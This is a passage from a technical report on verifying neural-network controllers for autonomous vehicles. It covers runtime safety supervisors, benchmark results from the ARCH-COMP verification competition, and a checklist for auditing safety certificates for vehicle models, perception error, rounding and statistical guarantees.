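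Computing time is another constraint. Pek, a roboticist at KTH in Stockholm, gives three reasons why earlier online methods were not ready for use: they were too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second or more, they gave no safety guarantee for unlimited time, and many offered no alternative when a plan failed. Fallback manoeuvres address the last two problems. Gruber and Althoff address the first in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* by starting with a coarse model that gives a quick but cautious answer, then refining it for as long as time allows. Running out of time therefore restricts the car's movement somewhat but doesn't make it unsafe.

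The induction also requires that the other road users stay within the predicted sets until the fallback is complete, and that the car can carry out the fallback as planned. If the predictions rely on traffic rules, the result is the legal safety described earlier. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* claims legal safety for a safety layer of this kind.

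The verifier needs no information about how the planner works. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes such a verifier as a way to get approval for driving software that uses AI or changes often, because the verifier can stay the same when the software changes. Its example verifier, for a race car's planned paths, used recorded data and still had trouble assessing collisions with moving vehicles. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies the idea to a system that chooses among several driving behaviours. Each behaviour must supply a fallback as well as its intended path, and the verifier checks the fallback against the worst that other road users could do.

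For the same reason, the guarantee applies to the supervised system, not to the learned policy. A policy that chose its actions at random would be just as safe under a sound supervisor, though the car would keep braking. Prebet and colleagues, for example, tested their first network in 1,000 runs behind a car that made an emergency stop, starting from states in which the rules guarantee that a crash is avoidable. On its own, the network crashed in 99.6 per cent of the runs. It never crashed with a monitor that replaced forbidden actions with braking, or with a shield that picked the network's highest-scoring allowed action.

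The guarantee holds only while the supervisor is in place, however long the car has driven safely with it. The record of interventions shows how often the policy would have broken the rules in the traffic it met. If the supervisor intervenes often, the car's behaviour depends mostly on the fallback, and the policy needs more training.

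## What current tools have verified

The best evidence of what current tools can prove about a policy without a supervisor is the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, in which developers ran their tools on the same problems and the same server. Two of the twelve problems involve cars, one following another vehicle and one driving to a parking position.

### Choosing among the tools

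| Tool | Methods it combines | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, carried through both the network and the vehicle model | A nonlinear vehicle model with several uncertain variables |
| CROWN-Reach | CROWN's linear bounds for the network, Taylor models for the vehicle, branch and bound | A larger network, or a wide initial set that needs splitting |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the vehicle | A narrow initial set and a need for quick answers |
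| immrax | CROWN's linear bounds with intervals or polytopes | Repeated checks during training, for a controller that reacts almost continuously |

No tool is fastest on every benchmark. On TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, JuliaReach verified two of the three controllers in under 0.15 s each, at least 20 times faster than CORA or CROWN-Reach. On the third, a ReLU network, JuliaReach had to split the initial set into 240 pieces and took 66 s, while CROWN-Reach split it into 12 and took 3 s. CORA was by far the fastest on the quadrotor, but it returned "unknown" for a double-pendulum controller that CROWN-Reach verified in 67 s and JuliaReach in 14 minutes. An analyst who gets an unknown verdict from one tool therefore has reason to try another before changing the controller.

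Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports the aircraft benchmark, which advances in discrete steps and switches between nine networks, so both teams wrote special code for it. A driving policy that chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating may need similar work. Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on benchmarks that included a quadrotor whose network picks from a fixed list of actions. Only three of the seven tools could represent the quadrotor. POLAR-Express verified it in 13 s and Verisig 2.0 in 961 s, while a combination of CROWN and Flow\* returned "unknown" after three hours.

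The same comparison exposed a bug in CORA, whose computed sets for another quadrotor problem did not contain the simulated runs. CORA's developers confirmed the bug, and the published results come from a corrected version. A second tool that uses different methods can catch such an error.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for a fifth tool, NNV, which did not take part in 2026. NNV uses star sets and was slower than the other tools on most of the problems they shared. But it also accepts recurrent networks and convolutional networks, the kind usually used to process images.

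### The cruise-control benchmark

The cruise-control problem described earlier has six state variables, which are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The ego car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the lead car at 32 to 32.2 m/s. While the lead car brakes for 5 s with a constant command of −2 m/s², the gap must never fall below 10 m plus 1.4 s times the ego car's speed.

All four tools verified this requirement in 2026. The table gives their computing times in seconds, together with those for the parking problem, which the benchmark set calls "unicycle":

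| Tool | Cruise control, 2025 | Cruise control, 2026 | Unicycle, 2025 | Unicycle, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.1 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.5 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| JuliaReach | 0.6 | 0.5 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| immrax (continuous control) | 0.07 | 0.12 | No result | No result |
| NNV | 26.8 | Did not enter | Unknown | Did not enter |

The cruise-control result is weaker than it sounds, because a car that ignored the lead car would also keep the required gap. In the worst starting case, the gap is 79 m, the ego car is travelling at 30.2 m/s and the lead car at 32 m/s. Over 5 s, the lead car slows to about 23 m/s and covers about 139 m. If the network commanded zero acceleration for those 5 s, the ego car would cover about 150.5 m. The final gap would be about 67.5 m, more than the 52 m required at the ego car's speed.

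A constant command would have to exceed about 0.9 m/s² to break the requirement. The proof therefore rules out strong acceleration towards a braking car, but it doesn't show that the network brakes. The car that never reacts would violate the requirement over 7 s, so a slightly longer horizon would make the benchmark a much better test of the controller.

The problem can still be hard for a verifier. Wang and colleagues tested seven tools on a different version, with a three-layer tanh network and other starting values. CORA verified it in 3.7 s, but Verisig 2.0 took 33 minutes, and three tools returned "unknown". One of the three was JuliaReach, which took only half a second on the 2026 version. The tools have changed since then, but a tool's success with one cruise controller is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

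### The unicycle benchmark

The unicycle problem has one car and no obstacles. A network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons updates the car's commands every 0.2 s. The car starts about 10.5 m from its target, moving at 1.5 m/s. After 10 s it must be inside a rectangle 1.2 m long and 0.4 m wide, with a heading within 0.06 radians of the target direction and a speed of at most 0.3 m/s.

Proving that the car reaches a goal requires the whole computed set to lie inside the goal region. JuliaReach's developers saw in simulations that the car reaches this region only at the last moment, which leaves little room for error. They split the initial set into 21 boxes and evaluated the final set at exactly 10 s instead of over the last time interval.

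The benchmark adds an unknown error of up to 0.0001 to the car's acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as constant during a run, so its result doesn't cover an error that changes over time. The difference is probably negligible, since an acceleration that small moves a car by at most 5 mm in 10 s, but a larger error would have to be modeled as changing over time.

The initial set is tiny. The starting positions fill a square 5 cm wide, the headings vary by 0.01 radians and the speeds by 0.01 m/s. Covering a square 1 m wide with pieces of that size would take 400 proofs, or about 53 minutes at CORA's speed. Also allowing the heading to vary by 0.2 radians would raise this to about 18 hours. These estimates hold only if the controller works throughout the larger range and each proof there is equally easy.

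### Where the tools reach their limits

No tool verified the docking spacecraft in either year. Neither JuliaReach nor CORA could compute tight enough reachable sets. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the target.

The starting values probably contribute too. At the closest starting point the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest allowed start is 0.396 m/s, so the initial set almost touches the unsafe set. A 2 per cent error in the computed speed is enough to produce an unknown verdict. JuliaReach proved the requirement after its developers halved the range of starting speeds, which widened the margin to about 0.2 m/s. For a driving problem, an analyst should likewise check how close the initial set is to the unsafe set before attributing an unknown verdict to the tool.

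The cart-pole problem is hard because its controller makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 s for 10 s. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed reachable sets looser. CORA's proof took 227 s and covers only the reduced initial set described earlier. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown".

For controllers that act at fixed intervals, every 2026 proof that covers the full specified initial set spans at most 50 decisions. Fifty decisions cover 5 s of driving at ten decisions per second, but only 1 s at fifty per second. A longer control period would reduce the number of decisions in a given time, but the car would react later.

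Because immrax assumes continuous control, the number of decisions doesn't affect it, but this assumption can change the verdict. In the single-pendulum problem, the controller updates every 0.05 s and has to bring the pendulum into a safe range within half a second. The other three tools verified this requirement. With continuous control, a simulated run from one corner of the initial set reaches that range too late, so immrax falsified the requirement, but both verdicts can be correct because the control timing differs.

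immrax's entry for another problem, the attitude control of a rotating body, is unclear in both reports. The results table marks it as falsified, while the accompanying text says that immrax verified it. Nobody should rely on that entry without running the tool again.

### Progress from 2025 to 2026

The 2025 and 2026 reports are easy to compare because the organisers kept the same twelve problems and the same type of server. All four returning tools gave the same verdict in both years on every instance they attempted. In 2025, only one additional instance had been verified, by CORA.

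The main change was that JuliaReach became faster on several problems. Its time fell from 16 to 7 s for the unicycle, from 232 to 66 s for the TORA problem with the ReLU network, and from 40 to 14 minutes for the double pendulum. JuliaReach's developers had rewritten its Taylor-model software, partly because changes in the Julia programming language had slowed the old version, so some of the gain may be speed it had previously lost. A few of its other results were slower.

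These comparisons measure progress on a fixed set of small problems, on which researchers may not have tried their newest methods. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that the tools are quickly getting closer to verifying controllers in ordinary traffic.

The published times also leave out the work of setting up a proof. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) confirm in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that all four tools' results are repeatable, but note that participants usually know the problems in advance and can tune their tools for them. Outside users usually start with the default settings. The organisers tried secret problems in the competition's category for linear and piecewise linear systems, but not in the category for neural-network controllers.

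The tuning can be extensive. JuliaReach's developers set its error tolerance to 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums and 0.5 for the docking problem, and they chose how to split each initial set. CORA's developers also adjusted its parameters for every benchmark. An analyst with a new car-following problem can expect to do similar tuning. CORA's time of 3.2 s for the cruise controller doesn't include that work.

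There is no standard file format for a complete closed-loop problem. The organisers distribute the networks in common formats and the equations as program code, but describe the requirements in plain text. Each team then enters the problem into its own tool, so two teams can more easily verify slightly different problems under the same name, as happened with the unicycle's disturbance and immrax's continuous control.

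### The distance to real traffic

Sasaki and colleagues call the competition's networks fairly simple. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The cruise controller receives the exact distance and relative speed, so the proof doesn't cover camera or radar errors. The only other vehicle follows a fixed command to brake at 2 m/s², a quarter of what tyres allow on a dry road. The platoon study described earlier has nine cars, but its proof covers half a second and assumes that every car runs a known network.

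Many driving systems now use a single large network to turn camera images into a steering command or a planned path. *Testing Between the Test Cases*, by Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), applies CROWN's bounds to small networks of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks only steer, while a conventional controller keeps the car at 8.9 m/s. They have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, so the largest is about a thousand times the size of the competition's cruise controller.

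The method asks how far fog, darkness or a low sun can change the steering. For each of many positions along a road, Ghalan and colleagues rendered one image in clear conditions and another in, say, fog, from exactly the same camera position. They then considered all blends of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier can handle such a large network because the blend has only one unknown, s, although even the smallest image has 7,056 numbers (84 × 28 pixels in three colours). It bounds the steering command for all values of s at once, splitting the range of s where necessary. On one of the two roads, calculating these bounds for 133 camera positions took minutes on one graphics processor.

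To find out how much steering error is acceptable, they used the kinematic bicycle model. With speed v, axle distance L and a constant steering error Δδ, the car drifts sideways in T seconds by about

v²T²Δδ / (2L)

The car has 0.668 m of room on each side of its lane. With L = 3.005 m, the allowed steering error came out at 1.2 per cent of the 70° steering limit, or 0.84°. T, the time an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves its lane, works out to about 1.85 s from these numbers. It was fitted to simulated driving on the first road and reused on the second.

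The calculation found conditions under which the networks trained only on clear images fail. Ghalan and colleagues also report a network that passes at the recorded conditions but has its worst steering error at an intermediate strength, which tests in clear weather and full fog would miss. They call their evidence for failures between the tested conditions preliminary.

This is not a closed-loop proof, because the images come from fixed positions. A car that steers wrongly sees the next image from somewhere else, and the bounds don't cover that image. The link between steering error and leaving the lane depends on T, which comes from simulations. If errors lasted twice as long, the allowed steering error would be only a quarter as large. The blended images also only approximate real fog, where distant objects fade before near ones, so fog of half the density doesn't look like an even blend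 of a clear and a foggy image. Finally, the criterion covers only leaving the lane, not hitting another vehicle.

Shallow, wide networks may be easier to verify than deep ones. In this work, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower, wider networks with the same number of neurons. Ghalan and colleagues therefore trained small, wide networks to imitate a larger one. They verified only the small networks, so the car must use one of those as its controller, just as it would have to use a decision tree extracted from a network.

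No closed-loop proof from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover a camera-based driving policy among other vehicles. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of systems that plan directly from sensor data, notes that formal verification of such policies is far less developed than benchmark testing. A closed-loop proof would need a model of the camera image for every combination of positions that the car and the other vehicles could reach. The verifier would then have to bound the network's output over all those images at each step, whereas the steering study varied one number at a time.

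## Auditing a safety certificate

A certificate for a driving policy can be mathematically correct and still not apply to the car on the road. The proof holds only for a specific policy, vehicle model, initial set, range of disturbances, unsafe set and horizon, so an auditor should first ask for all six in writing, along with the tool's version and settings. The auditor should then check that the verified network is the one in the car. The supplier may have retrained or compressed the network since the proof, or placed a filter between it and the brakes. Running both versions on the same recorded inputs exposes such a change.

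### Tyres, delay and friction

The two-car model assumes that the ego vehicle reaches its commanded acceleration at once, but real brakes take time to respond. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes a car brake on a test bench whose hydraulics respond 0.14 s after a command.

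Suppose the ego car has the same delay and starts 19 m behind a lead driver who keeps braking at 1 m/s². At the start, the ego car is accelerating at 1 m/s² and the gap is closing at 1 m/s. After one second the gap is 17.76 m instead of 18.0 m, which breaks the 17.8 m requirement. A model with a delay has to include recent commands in the state because the car has not carried them out yet. If a certificate's model ignores the delay, recorded decelerations will lag behind the predicted ones.

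A tyre's side force grows with its slip angle, the angle between where the wheel points and where it travels, but only up to a limit that a linear tyre model leaves out. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* uses a linear model with a front stiffness of 170,000 N per radian, which gives about 14,800 N at a slip angle of 5°. If grip limits the 1,500 kg car to 8 m/s², its front tyres can supply only about 6,500 N. A safety proof based on this model could therefore rely on a swerve that the real car can't perform. The printed equation for sideways motion also seems to have a sign error, because steering left pushes the car to the right. This may be only a misprint, but it is a reason to compare the published equations with the code.

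Friction varies from day to day. A car that can stop from 20 m/s in 25 m on a dry road needs 50 m if rain halves the grip.

The usual way to handle all these errors is to include them in the disturbance, within stated limits, but someone then has to show that the limits are wide enough. In the two-car example, the 0.2 m to spare at the second step could cover an unexplained 0.8 m/s² loss of braking during the first step.

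### Testing the model against recorded runs

Conformance testing compares the model's reachable sets with measurements. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains everything the real system could do at every time step of every possible test. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for safety results to carry over from the model to the system. But engineers can check it only on recorded runs.

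Lützow, Urbano and colleagues start from an ordinary model and add uncertain terms to it. A linear program finds limits for these terms that make the computed sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. They recorded eight braking runs from 100 km/h with the brake in different conditions, including hot, wet and corroded. No single set of fixed parameters predicted all the runs well. With limits fitted to six runs, the computed sets also contained the other two.

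If the limits have n adjustable parameters and m runs went into the fit, a new run stays inside the sets with an expected probability of at least

1 − n/(m + 1)

With six parameters and six runs, the guarantee is 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests. Reaching 99 per cent with six parameters would take 599 runs. The guarantee also applies only if the new run is of the same kind as the recorded ones. All eight recorded runs used the same commanded pressure, so even thousands of such runs would give no guarantee for gentle or repeated braking.

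The safety requirement determines how strict the conformance test must be. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three levels of conformance. Reachset conformance is enough for a minimum gap, which concerns one moment at a time. A rule such as "brake within half a second of the gap falling below 15 m" links several moments, so it needs trace conformance, which means the model can reproduce each run as a whole. Simulation conformance also requires the model to match the internal states, so engineers have to measure those too.

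An auditor should ask for recorded runs that nobody used to fit the model. A run that leaves the computed set proves the model wrong, and runs that cluster along one edge are a warning. A small change can cause a run to leave the set. When engineers doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller, the next recorded run left the sets computed before the change between 0.2 and 0.4 s into the test.

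### Errors in what the controller perceives

The two-car policy receives the exact gap and relative speed, but a camera-based controller acts on estimates. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, November 2025) proposes a method for proving safety despite errors in those estimates.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives every state x and time t a value V(x, t), the smallest safety margin that a run from there could reach in the worst case. The margin l(x) might be the distance to the edge of the road, counted as negative outside it. If V is zero or less, some allowed combination of disturbances leads to failure. An equation determines V backwards from the final time T, where V = l:

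min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0

H = the minimum of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d) over all allowed d and e

The function f gives the rate of change of the state, and d is the disturbance. Earlier versions assumed that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues fix the controller and treat its perception error e as a second disturbance, so the vehicle moves from x while the controller responds to x + e. For a simple control formula, they can compute H exactly. For a neural network, they use α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on the bounds described earlier, to find the range of possible commands, and then assume the worst command in that range. This can only lower V, so the result is conservative.

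In the first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s while a network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 s. Lin and colleagues proved that it does so for error limits that contain 99.68 per cent of the network's errors on a set of simulated images. When the limits contained 99.7 per cent of the errors, the original controller was unsafe, but they found other settings that were safe.

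That percentage applies to individual images rather than whole drives. A 20-second drive at ten images per second has 200 images. If the errors were independent, about 47 per cent of drives would include at least one image outside the limits. One such image may do no harm, but the proof no longer covers a drive that includes it.

In another test, a small ReLU network steered a rover around an obstacle. NNV, the star-set tool described earlier, failed to prove safety for a larger set of starting states than Lin and colleagues did. Its set was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 s, because it drew a new box after every step. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random runs from each of many starting states, using the conventional controller that a rover network had learned to imitate. The results settled after a tenth of the runs but missed many unsafe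 states, so stable results are poor evidence that testing has found every unsafe state.

The software solves the equation on a grid, so the computed V is an approximation. An auditor should ask for a bound on the grid error. The method suits only problems with few state variables, as does the grid of cells described earlier. The taxiing problem has three state variables, and the rover problem has three plus time.

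If a proof allows for perception error, its error limits should come from real images, including some taken in bad weather and darkness, and the auditor should check them against a more accurate reference sensor. Errors beyond the limits, or long runs of errors in one direction, would indicate a fault. Objects that the camera misses entirely need separate treatment, because a small error e cannot describe a car that is missing from the estimate.

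### Time steps and rounding

A certificate may cover only the instants when the controller acts, and it may replace the true motion with Euler steps. Analysts can often repair both faults by calculation. If each car's acceleration stays constant for half a second, the two-car model becomes g' = g + 0.5r + 0.125(a_lead − a), and after two steps the gap is

g = 20 + 0.911(g₀ − 20) + 0.63r₀ + 0.322w₀ + 0.125w₁

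The minimum gap is 18.01 m. The run that reaches it also has the smallest gap at every earlier moment, and its gap shrinks throughout, so the requirement holds for the whole second. The Euler formula gave 18.0 m, which is slightly too cautious, but in other cases it can overestimate the gap. For a larger problem, an auditor should ask for sets that cover whole time intervals and for a bound on the discretisation error. The error matters if halving the time step shifts the sets noticeably.

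Rounding errors are far smaller, since single precision represents distances near 20 m in steps of about two micrometres. However, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The verifier and the car's processor may add the same terms in different orders, so they may compute slightly different functions.

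Floating-point error matters when a proof has almost no margin, when two discrete actions have such similar scores that a tiny error can change the choice from braking to accelerating, or when the auditor doesn't trust the supplier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a search for inputs on which verifiers give wrong guarantees. It also shows that someone who can alter a network's weights or structure can make CROWN return a wrong result.

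A sound tool rounds its bounds outwards and accounts for how the car's processor does arithmetic. The 2020 work also suggests quantised networks, which avoid rounding error by using a limited set of exact values. A verdict that changes when the analyst repeats the calculation in higher precision was not a proof.

### Starting conditions and missing harms

A proof covers only drives that start inside its initial set. The auditor should check how often the system switches on inside that set in recorded driving, and what stops it from switching on elsewhere. In the neural-operator study, vehicles start at 4 to 8 m/s (14 to 29 km/h) on a straight road. The study's equations for sideways motion divide by the forward speed, so they can't describe a stationary car.

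The unsafe set can also be too narrow. In the two-car example it contains only small gaps to the lead vehicle, so the proof would hold even if the ego car braked so hard that another car hit it from behind. In the neural-operator study, which doesn't include pedestrians, a state is unsafe if the car leaves a 5 m wide road or touches another vehicle.

An auditor can ask for a list of harms with the inequality that covers each, then check that the unsafe set contains the final states of recorded or simulated crashes. Some requirements concern the order of events and can't be expressed as a set of states. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a formal language for such rules, which can express that something must happen within a given time.

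### Proofs and estimates that look alike

A proven reachable set and an estimated one look the same on a plot. An auditor can tell them apart by asking for the theorem that justifies the set and for every number in it that came from sampling or fitting.

Reachable sets computed from recorded data can still provide a proof, as long as the noise stays within a known limit. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) computes such sets without a vehicle model, by enclosing the next states of every model that fits the data under that limit. In a test with a small vehicle, the sets contained the path it actually took.

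The neural operator from December 2025 only estimates the reachable sets. It replaces the set calculation with a transformer network, which receives a centre and a half-width for each of six state variables and two commands, and returns the set for the next time step. The network was trained on a million examples computed by NNV. One step for one vehicle took about 0.1 s, compared with 10 s for NNV.

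The study measures accuracy by recall, the share of NNV's set of positions that the operator's set covers. Average recall in the single-vehicle test fell from 98.6 per cent at the first step to 95.1 per cent at the fifth. An over-approximation needs 100 per cent recall every time. If a set of positions is 2 m long and the missing 5 per cent is at the end facing the car ahead, the predicted set is 10 cm too short at that end.

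In 100 tests with one vehicle and 100 with two, the operator reached the same verdicts as NNV. With 100 agreements, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and according to the study, low recall could cause wrong verdicts. Containment is measured rather than proved, but a developer could still use the operator to sort through many candidate plans quickly, provided that a sound tool checks the chosen one. The simulated car also needs another safeguard, because when the operator rejects a command, the car brakes at 3 m/s² without any check that braking is safe.

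### What a statistical guarantee promises

Conformal prediction uses test results to bound the probability that a new run will fail. Xu and colleagues apply it to their tracking controller, which steers a simple car past obstacles. They score each run by how far the car strays from a series of safe regions and the target, so a score of zero means success. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 test runs, it has at most one chance in 1,001 of scoring worse than all of them. Every test run scored zero, so the new run has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success, which is the guarantee mentioned earlier.

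This probability is an average over the choice of test runs as well as the new run. The same 1,000 successes also give 95 per cent confidence that this particular controller fails in less than 0.3 per cent of runs. Both results assume that starting states are spread evenly over the initial set and that disturbances are independent from step to step.

The two-car example shows how much this assumption matters. The 17.8 m requirement can be violated within three steps, but only about one run in 1,400 violates it if the starting values and the lead driver's accelerations are random in this way. About half of 1,000-run tests would therefore find no violation and yield a 99.9 per cent guarantee. That guarantee would be correct for such random traffic, where 99.93 per cent of runs succeed. But behind a driver who brakes at 1 m/s² throughout, 1.1 per cent of runs fail, about 16 times as many.

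The auditor should ask what was random in the tests and why real traffic would follow the same distribution. The auditor can then repeat the tests with persistent disturbances, such as steady braking or a sensor that always reads too high, to see how much the result depends on that distribution.

### Are the proofs too narrow to matter?

Someone deciding whether to put a car on the road could reasonably give today's proofs little weight. They cover a few seconds, small networks, exact or nearly exact measurements and a handful of well-behaved vehicles. An unrecognised pedestrian or a patch of ice lies outside the model, so the proofs don't cover the failures people fear most. Marzari and colleagues add that real systems face conditions that change over time, and that many dangerous failures are rare events over long periods, which worst-case methods either miss or greatly exaggerate. A "verified"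 label could do harm if a company tests less because of it.

The reply is that a proof replaces a question about the network with questions about the road. If the proof is correct, a violation can occur only when an assumption fails:

probability of a violation ≤ probability that some assumption fails

Auditors can check a certificate's assumptions against driving data, although nobody can judge a network's safety by reading its weights. A car can measure how hard the vehicle ahead brakes. It can also compare its own motion with the computed sets, as engineers did after the change to the brake controller. Over many drives, these measurements show how often the assumptions hold.

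An alarm may come too late, though. In the two-car example, suppose the gap is 19 m and closing at 1 m/s, and the lead driver brakes at 3 m/s² instead of the allowed 1 m/s². After half a second the relative speed is −2 m/s, which shows that the lead driver broke the assumption. The gap is then 18.5 m, and it will shrink to 17.5 m in the next half second whatever the ego car does, because in this model an action changes the gap only after two steps. Monitoring helps only if the safety margin leaves time to react and the car has a verified fallback.

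The reply is convincing for a limited function such as following another car in one lane, because the controlled car can measure most of what the proof assumes. It is much weaker for a camera-based policy in a city, where the crucial assumption is that the cameras have missed nothing. A monitor that relies on the same cameras won't detect what they missed.

### A checklist for the auditor

| Subject | Ask for | Sign of a fault |
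|---|---|---|
| Controller | The verified network, with every filter and limit around it | The car's computer gives different outputs for the same inputs |
| Vehicle model | Equations, error limits and recorded runs not used for fitting | A run leaves the computed set, or many runs crowd along one edge |
| Delay | Response times, with pending commands included in the state | The car's motion lags behind the prediction |
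| Perception | Error limits from real images, and the rate of missed objects | Errors exceed the limits or persist in one direction |
| Other drivers | The accelerations and manoeuvres that the proof allows | Recorded traffic goes beyond them |
| Control timing | The decision times used in the proof and in the car | The proof assumes continuous reactions, but the car reacts at intervals |
| Motion between decisions | Sets that cover whole time intervals | A finely sampled simulation finds a violation between steps |
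| Discretisation | A bound on the difference from the true motion | Halving the time step shifts the sets |
| Rounding | Outward rounding, and the arithmetic used in the car | Higher precision changes the verdict |
| Initial set | The share of real drives that start inside it | The system switches on outside it |
| Unsafe set | A list of harms with an inequality for each | A known crash falls outside it |
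| Horizon | The seconds covered, and what keeps the car safe afterwards | A slightly longer simulation ends in a violation |
| Proof or estimate | The theorem, and every fitted or sampled number in it | A simulated run leaves the set, or recall is below 100 per cent |
| Probability | What was random, and from which distribution | Persistent disturbances raise the failure rate |
| Monitoring | An alarm for each assumption and a verified response | The alarm comes too late to prevent the violation |
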